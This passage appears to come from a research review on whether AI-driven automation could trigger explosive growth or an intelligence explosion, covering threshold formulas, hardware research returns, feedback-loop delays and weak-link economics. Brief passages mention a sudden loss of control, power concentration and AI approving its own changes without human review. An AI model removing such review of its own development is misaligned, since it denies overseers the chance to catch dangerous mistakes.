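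With more sectors there are more feedback loops, and some pass through several sectors. Cunningham and colleagues' general test for explosive growth uses a table that shows, for every pair of sectors, the percentage by which discovery in one speeds up when the other gets 1% better. The table's dominant eigenvalue, which is the factor by which an effect grows per round after many rounds, must be above 1. In the example with two sectors and spillovers of 0.5, it is about 1.05.

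### The condition for a whole economy

Davidson and colleagues apply this reasoning to an economy with four sectors. One produces goods and services. The other three do research, on software, on hardware and on everything else that makes the economy more productive. Growth is explosive if

f_Y + r_S f_S + r_H f_H + r_A f_A / (1 − a) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| f_Y | Share of the tasks in producing goods and services that AI does | Varies |
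| f_S, f_H, f_A | Share of the tasks that AI does in software, hardware and general research | Varies |
| r_S | Returns to software research | 1 |
| r_H | Returns to hardware research | 5 |
| r_A | Returns to general research | 0.32 |
| 1 − a | Labour's share of income (a is the share of capital) | About 0.6 |

The formula is easiest to understand by following a 1% increase in AI labour. The amount of AI labour depends on how efficient the software is, how much computation a dollar buys, and how many dollars are spent on chips. A 1% rise in any of these raises AI labour by 1%.

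AI does a share f_S of the tasks in software research, so 1% more AI labour means f_S percent more research. Software then improves by r_S f_S percent. In the same way, hardware improves by r_H f_H percent.

The other two terms capture how AI labour raises economic output, which pays for more chips. In the production of goods, 1% more AI labour directly raises output by only about 0.6 × f_Y percent, since labour accounts for about 60% of production. But a richer economy also invests in more buildings and machines, which eventually multiplies the direct gain by 1/0.6, so the total gain is about f_Y percent. General research makes the whole economy more productive by r_A f_A percent, and the extra investment again multiplies this by 1/0.6.

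Adding the four effects gives the percentage by which AI labour rises in the next round. If that percentage is above 1, each round is bigger than the one before. Equivalently, according to Davidson and colleagues, growth explodes if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

With their values, the left side of the condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5 f_H + 0.53 f_A

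Suppose AI does 10% of the tasks in every sector. The sum is then 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.053, or about 0.75. An extra 1% of AI labour leads to another 0.75%, then 0.57%, and so on. The gains shrink each round and add up to about 4%, four times the initial increase. If AI does 13.3% of the tasks in every sector, the sum reaches 1 and the gains no longer shrink.

The formula relies on a generous assumption about how humans and AI work together, which economists call Cobb–Douglas. If AI does 20% of the tasks in a field and the amount of AI labour rises a thousandfold, the field's output quadruples, even though the humans doing the other 80% work no faster. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, and have extended the model to include them.

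### How much would AI have to do?

| Where AI does the tasks | Share of tasks at which growth becomes explosive |
|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | About 100% |

Hardware research matters far more than anything else. Once AI does hardware research, adding the rest of the economy lowers the threshold only from 20% to 13%. According to the column, a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as one in producing goods, but the coefficients in the formula give a factor of five. A task in hardware research counts about nine times as much as one in general research.

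Software research would have to be fully automated to produce explosive growth on its own, because the model sets its returns at exactly 1, the border between fading and accelerating progress. If the returns were 2, automating half of it would be enough.

Gains in several sectors can therefore cross the threshold when each would fall short. Suppose AI does 60% of software research and 5% of everything else. The sum is

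0.05 + 0.60 + 5 × 0.05 + 0.53 × 0.05 ≈ 0.93

so growth speeds up for a while and then settles at a higher rate. If AI's share of hardware research rises from 5% to 10% and nothing else changes, the sum rises to about 1.18, and growth is explosive. To get the same increase from software, AI would have to do 85% of software research instead of 60%.

Gains in several dimensions can raise growth substantially without making it explosive. Davidson and colleagues calculate that the economy's growth rate would double if AI did 8% of the tasks in every sector, where the sum is only 0.6. An economy that had grown by 2% a year would then grow by 4% a year indefinitely, without further acceleration.

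If AI did 26% of all software research, as it did of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, it would need to do only about 15% of hardware research for the sum to reach 1, even if nothing else were automated. That threshold may seem close, since AI already does a good part of the work of chip design.

But 26% is one company's figure, and it measures work done under supervision. The larger problem is that AI agents writing circuit code or shrinking a multiplier are not doing the kind of hardware research behind the value of 5. That value comes from the number of transistors on a chip, which has risen mostly because manufacturers learned to make transistors smaller. To count towards f_H in the sense that justifies the 5, AI would have to do the research of companies like TSMC and ASML, much of which consists of making and measuring wafers.

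### Where the value for hardware comes from

If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, hardware research accounts for two-thirds of the sum. The low thresholds therefore depend mainly on whether the returns to hardware research are really 5.

The estimate comes from data in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper showed that doubling chip density at the usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and gave this as a leading example of falling research productivity. The same data also imply that hardware research has had exceptionally high returns. Density doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or roughly 21.5 times in all, while research increased 18-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of research therefore came with slightly more than 5 doublings of density.

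The growth rate per chip researcher thus fell by a factor of 18, but each doubling of chip research still yielded about 15 times as many doublings of productivity as a doubling of research in general. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that productivity doubles once for about every three doublings of research, which gives the 0.32 in the formula.

The 18-fold figure depends on which companies and spending it includes. The 2017 working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* covers 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, and uses several methods to separate chip research from the rest of their work. The table below divides the growth of chip density, 35% a year, by the growth of research under each of four measures, and gives the thresholds that would follow.

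| Measure of research | Growth of research per year | Returns to hardware research | Threshold if AI does the same share everywhere | Threshold for hardware research alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: each company's research, weighted by its share of chip patents | 4.8% | 7.3 | 10% | 14% |
| Baseline | 6.8% | About 5 | 13% | 20% |
| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of other chips | 7.6% | 4.6 | 14% | 22% |
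| Intel only | 13.6% | 2.6 | 20% | 39% |

The Intel figure is too pessimistic. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its research grew much faster than the field's. The other measures agree fairly well, and even Intel's would put the threshold at only a fifth of all tasks. If the measure of research were the only problem, the result would be quite robust.

### Does the 5 measure thinking?

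The more serious problem is that research may not have produced all of the progress. While chip density rose, companies were also building ever more expensive factories, buying better machines and learning from making billions of chips. The research figures include these only where a company recorded the cost as research, but the calculation attributes the entire gain to research. Ord points out that Moore's law has needed increasing amounts of capital as well as labour.

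*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes this as a general weakness of such estimates. If a measure of research leaves out better equipment or ideas from neighbouring fields, the returns to what it does include can look too high. Bloom and colleagues considered whether ideas from other fields threatened their conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find, and decided they did not. If chipmakers had drawn useful ideas from materials science, the chipmakers' own research would look more productive than it was, and the true decline in its productivity would be even steeper. That defence is sound, but the same error would make 5 an overestimate, and Davidson and colleagues need the number itself to be right.

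If half of the gain in density came from sources other than measured research, the returns to hardware research would be about 2.5. The share of work AI must do before growth becomes explosive would then rise from 13% to 20% if that share were the same everywhere, and from 20% to 40% for hardware research alone. If the returns were 1, the same as for software, the threshold with equal shares everywhere would be 28%. Growth could still become explosive, but only when AI did a large part of the economy's work.

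The figure for research spending also reflects more than researchers' thinking. The 2017 paper divides companies' research budgets by the average income of men with a university degree to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired, but the budgets also paid for laboratory equipment and materials. If half the money went on these, an AI that did 20% of the engineers' tasks would be doing only about 10% of hardware research. The supply of equipment and materials would grow only as fast as the economy, while AI labour would grow faster because it also benefits from better software and chips.

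The sudden arrival of AI researchers could lower the returns too. According to the working paper, researchers might duplicate each other's work more if their number doubled within a year than if it grew gradually. Research on chips grew by 6.8% a year in the paper's data, so it took about a decade to double, while a software company can double the number of its agents in weeks.

### Will the returns last?

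The data end in 2014, and Bloom and colleagues assumed that density had grown at the same rate throughout. Since then, the hardware that matters for AI has improved somewhat more slowly. AI chips have recently become about 30% more cost-effective each year, or 26% on the scale that gives 35% for density. The returns would be just under 4 if research on chips were still growing by 6.8% a year, but only 1 if the rush into AI chips had raised that growth to 26%. It is unclear which is closer to the truth, because these figures don't include current research spending on AI chips.

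Density also differs from cost, and the model is about how much computation the economy can afford. A chip with twice as many transistors is worth less to an AI developer if it costs more to make. Ord adds that physics must eventually limit how far Moore's law can go, which hardly matters for a forecast of the next few doublings but does matter for a model that predicts infinity.

The whole method is also statistically doubtful. Erdil and colleagues re-examined the data that Bloom and colleagues had used for the American economy. Research and productivity both rose so steadily that 67 years of data contain only about as much information as three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from that of harder problems. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the measured research had no effect on productivity. Assuming it had some effect, they estimated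 returns of about 0.25.

This changes the threshold very little. Replacing 0.32 with 0.25 raises it only from 13.3% to 13.5%, because general research contributes little to the sum. Uncertainty about the returns to software research matters only slightly more. Halving those returns raises the threshold to about 14%, and doubling them lowers it to 12%. Erdil and colleagues think their criticism applies to the other industries in the study too, and they cite Guzey and colleagues (2021), who found the choice of research measure especially questionable for Moore's law. For Moore's law, the criticism would affect the one number on which the threshold strongly depends.

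### From threshold to date

Growth will accelerate once the threshold is crossed, but this could take anywhere from a few years to many decades. Davidson and colleagues note that just above the threshold, their equations may take many decades to reach infinity. Their simulations give dates for three cases.

| AI's share of tasks | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8% in every sector | 0.60 | The growth rate doubles and then stays constant |
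| 60% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.93 | Growth settles at a higher rate |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | Infinity after 16 years |
| 60% in software research, 10% in hardware research, 5% elsewhere | 1.18 | Explosive, no date given |
| 100% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | Infinity within six years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | Infinity after 9 years |

The paper contradicts itself about two of these dates. A figure's caption gives 16 years for 15% and 9 years for 20%, but the main text reverses them. The caption must be right, since more automation can't delay the explosion.

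Fully automating software research leads to an earlier explosion than 20% automation everywhere, although its sum is lower. This is probably because software already improves much faster than the rest of the economy, so an acceleration that begins there starts from a higher speed. A larger sum therefore doesn't necessarily mean an earlier explosion, and automation shares alone are not enough to predict its timing.

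The dates also depend on the investment rate, and the simulations use unrealistic rates. AI capital spending was approaching 1% of world output in 2026, and people would have to give up a good deal of consumption to raise it to 10%. An economy that invested 1% of its output in chips every year would have far fewer chips than one that invested 10%. But in both, 1% more output would pay for 1% more chips, so the threshold would be the same. A low investment rate delays the explosion without preventing it, so the threshold is more trustworthy than the dates.

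The simulated dates also depend on the assumption that every small gain goes back into research immediately, whereas real feedback loops advance in steps. Ord illustrates the difference with an equation where the rate of improvement is the square of the current level. If improvement is continuous, the level reaches infinity at a finite date, but if it comes in steps of fixed duration, the number of digits in the level roughly doubles with each step, so growth is extremely fast but the level is always finite.

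Chips take a long time to develop. OpenAI's Jalapeño was due to take about 29 months from the start of work to its first deployment. Six years allows only two and a half such cycles, or a few more if generations overlap. Software could go through many cycles in that time, so a dramatic acceleration within six years is possible. But it would have to come mostly from software, while the model's low thresholds come mostly from chip hardware, which has the highest returns but is one of the slowest sectors to use them.

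Finally, the formula takes AI's share of the tasks as an input, so it can't predict when AI will do 13% of the world's work or whether the share will keep rising after that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* starts instead from how fast AI takes over research tasks, which developers can observe today.

### The missing loop through training

In the model, a richer economy buys more chips and runs more AI workers on them, but does not use the chips to train a better AI. Ord says such models describe an explosion of labour, in which the number of workers grows but their intelligence stays the same. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent, and would presumably choose the best mix of adding workers and improving their intelligence.

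Cunningham and colleagues built on the model and added training. In their version, acceleration sustains itself if the sum of three effects is above 1:

- the software loop
- the loops in which better AI raises output, and the output pays for more training computation and more data
- the loops in which the output pays for more experiments and for running more AI researchers

They have not yet estimated the last two, but they roughly estimate that the software loop yields a gain of 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A gain of 15% would be enough on its own, so the software loop supplies about 0.6 of the required 1, and the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4.

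Training computation alone could be enough if each point gained on a model's score raised the money available for computation by about 6%. Increasing training computation 2.7-fold adds about 6.5 points, so the loop through training would contribute 6.5 × 0.06, or roughly 0.4. To meet this condition, better models would have to multiply a company's revenue by about 2.5 over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

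This threshold isn't high for a single company. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026. Some of that growth would have happened without better models, as more businesses learned to use the existing ones, and we can't tell how much came from the improvements. Still, the loops might already sustain an acceleration within a company that can buy chips at constant prices.

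The economic loop would need AI to raise output by 6% for each point that models gain. The executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite expected AI to raise their firms' output by only 0.8% over three years. Models will probably gain far more than one point in that time, so the effect per point is a small fraction of 1%. If the executives are right, the economic loop contributes almost nothing at present, and explosive growth would have to come almost entirely from the software loop.

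Cunningham and colleagues include training computation in their model but leave hardware research to future work. The model by Davidson and colleagues has hardware research but no training, and adding training would make an explosion easier because it would add a feedback loop without removing any.

### Which of the five dimensions does the model include?

The model by Davidson and colleagues includes algorithms and chips as research sectors, and computing power as something the economy buys with its output. It allows all three to affect one another to a greater extent than any other model considered so far does.

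It doesn't treat the division of work among agents as something that can improve. To account for researchers getting in each other's way, it lowers the returns to research by a fixed amount, estimated from human researchers. AI teams with better tools might coordinate better than human researchers do, or they might reach a ceiling like the one Trammell describes. In either case, the values of r would be wrong.

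The model includes robots only indirectly. Its AI workers consist of software and chips, with no bodies to build. If robots took over physical work, they would raise f_Y, the share of tasks that AI does in producing goods. They would also raise f_H, since much chip research is physical.

The formula can still be used to check the idea of an industrial explosion. If AI and robots did all the work of producing goods but no research, f_Y would be 1 and the sum would be exactly 1. The economy would grow fast, doubling at regular intervals. Binder found the same result using input-output tables for an economy run by robots with unchanged technology. Any contribution from research would push the sum above 1. If robots did half of all production, they would contribute 0.5, and AI would need to do only 10% of hardware research to contribute the other 0.5.

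The simulations also leave out the time it takes to build things. A dollar of investment becomes computing power without any wait for a fab, a power station or a permit. This makes little difference to the threshold, because a delay changes when a gain arrives but not its size. It could affect the dates more than all the uncertainty about the returns to research does.

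## In what order would the dimensions speed up, and how far could each go?

Without delays, the formula for explosive growth gives no order of events. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, propose one. They sort the ways in which AI could improve AI into three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and everything else about AI systems except the hardware.
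- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and each chip gets better.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run fabs, including the mining, transport and construction that fabs depend on, and the number of chips grows.

Algorithms belong to the software loop, chip design to the chip technology loop and robots to the chip production loop. Computing power has no loop of its own, because the world's total grows only when fabs make more chips, and the scheme leaves out the revenue that pays for them. Dividing work among agents has no loop either. Better coordination tools are software, but they would raise the returns to research in all three loops.

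Davidson and colleagues call their choice of three loops natural but somewhat arbitrary. Chip technology is the least uniform of the three. A fab can often start printing a new chip design without delay, but it must wait for ASML to build a new lithography machine and then for the machine to be installed.

### Software first, fabs last

The table gives the main delay in each loop, with rough estimates of how likely the loop is to sustain acceleration and how much it could add before reaching physical limits.

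| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into fabs, and many months to print the chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude on Earth |

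The fastest loop is therefore the least likely to keep accelerating, and the slowest is the most likely.

The "many months" estimate is based on Nvidia's sales. Its revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so it would take roughly a year to make as many chips of a new type as there are existing AI chips. A developer could equip its largest training runs sooner by giving them a bigger share of the new chips.

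Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first because all of it happens on computers. AI companies can also generate the necessary training data and observe every step of the work, and they have the most to gain from automating software research because its feedback loop has the shortest delays. Chip research is harder to automate because its tasks are more varied and its experiments are physical. Much of the expertise is also held at companies that don't develop AI, where it passes from master to apprentice. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

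The evidence from 2026 mostly fits this order. AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, while humanoid robots in factories were still largely experimental. Chip design has moved faster than the argument suggests. OpenAI now designs its own chips and has worked on AMD's circuits, which gives it some of the data that AI companies used to lack. Research on manufacturing processes still depends on making and measuring wafers. Within chip technology, design may therefore speed up soon after software, and process research much later.

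A later loop would add to the earlier ones, since better chips allow new software improvements even after progress on the old chips has stalled. The three types of intelligence explosion in the title differ in which loops drive them. The software loop alone drives a software explosion, the software and chip technology loops drive an AI-technology explosion, and all three loops drive a full-stack explosion.

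### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities are based on estimates of r, the returns to research, and apply only once AI does all the work in a loop. Forethought, the research institute that published the analysis, estimates that r for software is around 1 or slightly higher, which is why it gives software a probability of 50%.

For chip technology, it starts from the historical r of about 5. It lowers this to 3 by assuming that researchers' thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, then doubles it to 6 because better chips can run more AI workers and train more capable ones. Finally, it reduces r to about 4 because the easiest discoveries are gone. An r of 4 would normally justify more than 65%, but many experts think that today's chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, and the historical value has all the weaknesses of the formula for explosive growth.

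In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is about 1 without any research. If the robots also help improve robot technology, r rises above 1. Scarcer raw materials would lower r, but Forethought notes that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity.

The 80% is the probability that growth accelerates at all, even very slightly. If r were 1.1, the number of robots would have to double ten times before it grew twice as fast.

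When several loops run together, their values of r add up. Forethought therefore puts the chance of acceleration higher, at 75% for software and chip technology combined and 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough alone would already be about 83% for two loops and 97% for three. Forethought's lower figures make sense because the loops could fail for the same reason. For example, all three are weak if extra intelligence hardly speeds up research.

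All these figures exclude the effects of obstacles such as regulation and conflict, so the real chances are lower. They are also judgements rather than the output of a statistical model, and Forethought describes the work as a rough research note.

### How much room is left?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the room for growth in each loop. For software, it compares AI training with a human lifetime of learning, during which the brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations. Forethought assumes that training an AI as good as the best humans will at first take about 10²⁹ operations, a figure it gets by extrapolating from GPT-2 and GPT-4 to a future GPT-6. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need five orders of magnitude fewer operations.

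Software could probably become more efficient than the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and the brain learns from very little data for its size. Evolution also had to build it from living cells. Davidson and Houlden estimate that improving on all this could save another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. (The summary of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives 13, but its main text and tables give 12.)

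This is the least certain of the three estimates. If the first AI at that level needed only 10²⁷ operations to train, the estimate would fall from 12 orders of magnitude to 10. Evolution has probably also had a long time to optimise how infants learn, so better teaching might save less than Forethought assumes. Ho and colleagues estimate a threefold gain per year for pretraining, and at that pace 12 orders of magnitude would take about 25 years.

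Forethought measures chip technology by the number of operations a chip can do per joule. Epoch AI estimates that the present kind of chip could improve about 200-fold, or roughly two orders of magnitude, which would take about 16 years at the recent rate of 40% a year. A more distant bound is Landauer's limit, the least energy physically needed to erase a bit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. An operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so the limit is around 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips managed about 10¹³ in 2025, which is lower by a factor of about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go beyond this limit.

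Forethought estimates the limit on chip production from the energy the chips could use. In early 2025, AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, so their share could perhaps grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

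AI has already used some of this room for growth. By late 2025, AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, equivalent to around 1% of the world's average electricity use, so their share could no longer grow 100-fold. The estimate also doesn't account for whether anyone could build the necessary fabs and solar panels, so it is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

Adding the gains from each loop gives 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute for a software explosion, 18 for an AI-technology explosion and 23 for a full-stack explosion, or 32 if it used all of the sun's energy. In recent years, three orders of magnitude of effective compute have improved capability about as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If this relationship continued, software would allow four more such jumps, chip technology another two, and chip production another two to five.

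The relationship might not continue. Ord points out that even with unlimited effective compute, today's methods might fail in areas where no algorithm can score the answers. An explosion could also stall far below the physical limits if neural networks are the wrong design, or if nobody has the data to teach certain skills.

### Gradual, bumpy or rapid

Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip technology together are not enough to sustain acceleration. A full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024, because building things takes time, and speeds up until effective compute doubles within months or less.

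In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down. The hardware loops take over later, somewhat slowly at first and eventually extremely fast. In the rapid scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI is good enough to shorten the delays in making chips and building fabs, so the hardware loops start before anyone notices a slowdown.

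Even the rapid scenario is slower than the "fast takeoff" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014, in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues think such a takeoff is very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a new model takes months.

The type of explosion would affect who gains power from it.

| Type of explosion | Who would control it | Countries most likely to take part |
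|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms | United States |
| AI-technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for the chip supply chain | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Full-stack | The same groups, plus owners of mines, power plants and other industry | The countries above, China, the Gulf states and many others |

A software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company, whose leaders might then use their AI to stage a coup. A full-stack explosion would spread power more widely, since no company owns a whole industrial economy. It would favour countries with strong industry and permissive rules, and authoritarian governments might be able to make their citizens save more and consume less. China's 59% share of new factory robots in 2025 fits this expectation.

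However, a lead gained in one scenario could carry over into the others. The winner of a large software explosion would have by far the best AI for designing chips and robots, and could bargain with the owners of fabs and mines from a very strong position. Power would be widely spread mainly in the gradual scenario, where no early software explosion gives anyone such a lead.

Forecasters disagree about which feedback loop matters most. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* divides them into two camps. The first, which includes many computer scientists, physicists and philosophers, expects algorithms to drive an intelligence explosion over 3 to 12 months, with chips and robots following. The second, mostly economists, expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. The first camp worries most about a sudden loss of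 control or a sudden concentration of power, and the second about people gradually losing influence.

### How delays shape growth

The physical limits are so distant that something else would probably slow progress first. Twelve orders of magnitude are about 40 doublings. In the worked example by Chan and colleagues, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If that continued for 40 doublings, the next one would take about four minutes, which is too short to train and test a new model.

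The example has this problem because its equation treats feedback as instantaneous, as most models of self-improvement do. Ord compares real feedback to the feedback between a loudspeaker and a microphone 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. Steps that short hardly matter, but in AI development a step can last months or years.

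Ord therefore models capability, A, as a sequence of steps. The AI after n trips around the loop determines how much the next trip adds:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Each trip also has its own generation time, T(n). Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if both the generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and capability grows without limit as the number of trips increases.

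No finite gain per trip, however large, can make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If they fall from one year to a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total has no limit, so capability stays finite at every date. If they shrink only slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, their total is finite, and capability reaches infinity within that time even if the trips add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

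The table gives an example in which each trip doubles algorithmic efficiency and the first takes three months. In the last column, each trip takes 20% less time than the one before, until the time reaches a minimum of half a month.

| Trips completed | Gain in efficiency | Months needed, fixed three-month cycle | Months needed, each cycle 20% shorter | Months needed, 20% shorter down to half a month |
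|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 15 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 | About 1,000-fold | 30 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| 20 | About a million-fold | 60 | 14.8 | 18.5 |
| 40 | About a trillion-fold | 120 | Just under 15 | 28.5 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 15 | Never |

If every cycle took the same time, software would take ten years to reach Forethought's limit of 12 orders of magnitude. If cycles kept shrinking, it would take less than 15 months. If cycles could not shrink below half a month, progress could not become infinite in a finite time, but software would still reach the limit in under two and a half years.

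Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely. In that case, he expects growth to go through four phases. It starts at the steady rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerates as AI shortens the generation time. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is steady again but much faster. It levels off as the technology approaches its limits. In the last column of the table, growth accelerates for the first ten trips and then continues at six times its original speed.

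A fixed cycle doesn't guarantee slow growth, though. If successive trips multiplied efficiency by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, six trips would bring more than a trillion-fold gain in 18 months. Ord's theorem therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, and its practical importance depends on how much a single trip can raise efficiency.

Two other papers reach similar conclusions with different equations. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds a fixed delay to the standard growth equation, so that each improvement takes time to reach the AI workforce. Growth then never becomes infinite at a finite date, whatever the value of r. If r is above 1, the exponent of capability is eventually multiplied by r during each delay. With an r of 1.4 and a delay of three months, a 10-fold gain would become a gain of about 7,000-fold within a year. The proof does not cover systems that also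 have instantaneous feedback, and some software improvements feed back almost instantly.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the strength of the feedback separately from its delay. In this model, the delay affects how soon anyone could see whether progress is sustaining itself. As research gets faster, the delay starts to limit progress, unless poor coordination among researchers limits it first.

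Delays also make an explosion harder to recognise. Ord gives the example of growth that rises from 10% one month to 20% the next and 30% the month after. The standard equation would lead an observer to expect infinity at a finite date, but growth that kept rising in this way would never reach it. A value of r above 1 over a few years is some evidence for an explosion, but it isn't conclusive, because the result depends on how the returns and the generation time change later.

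In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds the possibility credible. He doesn't think the slower outcomes are safe. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Which delays could shrink?

If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of training a better one in the same time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a central estimate that software must double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast, if models don't need retraining. Halving the training time requires one more doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

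The delay from retraining matters much more if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one simulation, software reaches infinity after 5 months without retraining, 10 months if the first training run takes 30 days, and 16 months if it takes 100 days. By Ord's argument, the last two times are too short, because they require training runs to shrink to almost nothing.

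Training probably has a minimum length, since each step starts from the result of the step before. If a run needed a million steps of one second each, it would take about 12 days however many chips shared the work. Faster chips or algorithms that need fewer steps could shorten the run.

Other software improvements are much quicker. Ord notes that an AI could take seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Davidson and colleagues think that improvements after training might briefly let effective compute double every day, about 100 times the recent pace. But both expect these gains to run out unless someone also trains a better model.

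Delays in chip technology vary more widely. AI can already design a small processor in hours, and the time needed to design a leading AI chip could plausibly shrink from many months to weeks. Manufacturing is harder to speed up. About half a year passed between the tape-out of OpenAI's Jalapeño and its first working chips. Some of that time was probably spent in a queue, which a company could pay to jump, but a wafer still has to go through hundreds of process steps in order. The longest delay is in developing new manufacturing technology. Ord estimates that a successor to the extreme ultraviolet lithography in ASML's best machines would take decades.

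The delay in getting more computing power depends on how a developer gets it. Renting existing chips can take days, while building the largest data centres takes up to two years and building fabs takes longer. Robots could shorten construction by working around the clock, and companies could prepare sites and order equipment before they needed it, but concrete would still need time to harden. The one-year estimates for doubling the number of robots and factories already assume very fast construction, so doubling them in days would require very different technology.

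AI agents that divide research among themselves can exchange results almost instantly, so the remaining delay comes from experiments that need the results of earlier ones and from people who review the work. A company could remove the review delay by letting AI approve its own changes. That would cost less than shortening the cycle with any new chip, but it would also remove a chance to catch a dangerous mistake before it passed to the next generation of AI.

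Experience may be harder to speed up. Ord told Wiblin that even a newly trained superintelligent AI might resemble a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. He guesses that it could need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the work. Copies could pool what they learned, but they couldn't learn from events that haven't happened yet. The need for experience would probably delay the hardware loops more than the software loop, because AI companies can let their systems practise on the companies' own research, whereas much chipmaking knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced engineers.

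Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Companies can measure generation times far more easily than r. If the time to train a leading model fell from three months to one month, and each new model still brought as large a gain as the last, progress would be accelerating regardless of the economic estimates.

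## Can one slow dimension hold back the rest?

A slow dimension might reduce the value of progress in the others as well as delay it. If the five dimensions are complements, fast progress in four of them is worth little until the fifth catches up. Most economists who doubt explosive growth rely on some version of this argument.

### Weak links

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes its main illustration from the economist Charles Jones. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, although nearly everything else on board worked. Economists call such a part a weak link, and economies have them too. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that we have 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive.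 Computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert.

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. In their model, AI takes over more and more of the tasks of making goods and finding new ideas. Growth can become explosive if AI does all of them, but a few essential tasks that only people can do may prevent it. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* connects this with a pattern in rich countries. Televisions and food have become cheap, but they are poor substitutes for health care and education, which have hardly become more efficient. People therefore spend a growing share of their income on these services, and overall growth slows.

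Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another. The table gives the formula's results for software (about 2% of the American economy) and for half of all paid work (about a third of the economy).

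| σ | Gain in output from infinite software | Gain from infinite automation of half of all paid work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. At that value, an AI that did half of all paid work perfectly and at no cost would raise output by about 19% (they print 18%, but the formula gives 19%), or about as much as nine years of ordinary growth.

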